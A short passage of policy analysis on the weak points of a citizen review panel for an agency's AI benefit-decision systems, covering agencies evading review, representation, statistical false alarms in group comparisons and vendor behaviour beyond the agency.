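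The agency might also avoid the panel by describing a new AI system as a software update or an emergency measure, so the panel would need the power to decide which systems it reviews, subject to appeal in court. The elected members might not represent recipients who never vote. And if the panel mistakenly turned down a system that would have corrected many wrongful denials, those denials would stand. Recipients could be given a way to overturn a refusal by vote, but an agency that wanted to buy the system might then campaign to have the refusal overturned.

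If the agency reported by group and compared 40 groups using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, about two would appear to have been treated differently by chance alone. Figures for very small groups would also be unreliable and might reveal private information about individuals.

The design would do little about harms outside the agency. A vendor could sell the rejected system elsewhere, and the panel would have no say in how fast the system's developer built more powerful models. Panels at several agencies could refuse together until the vendor changed its product, but a vendor with enough private customers could ignore them.
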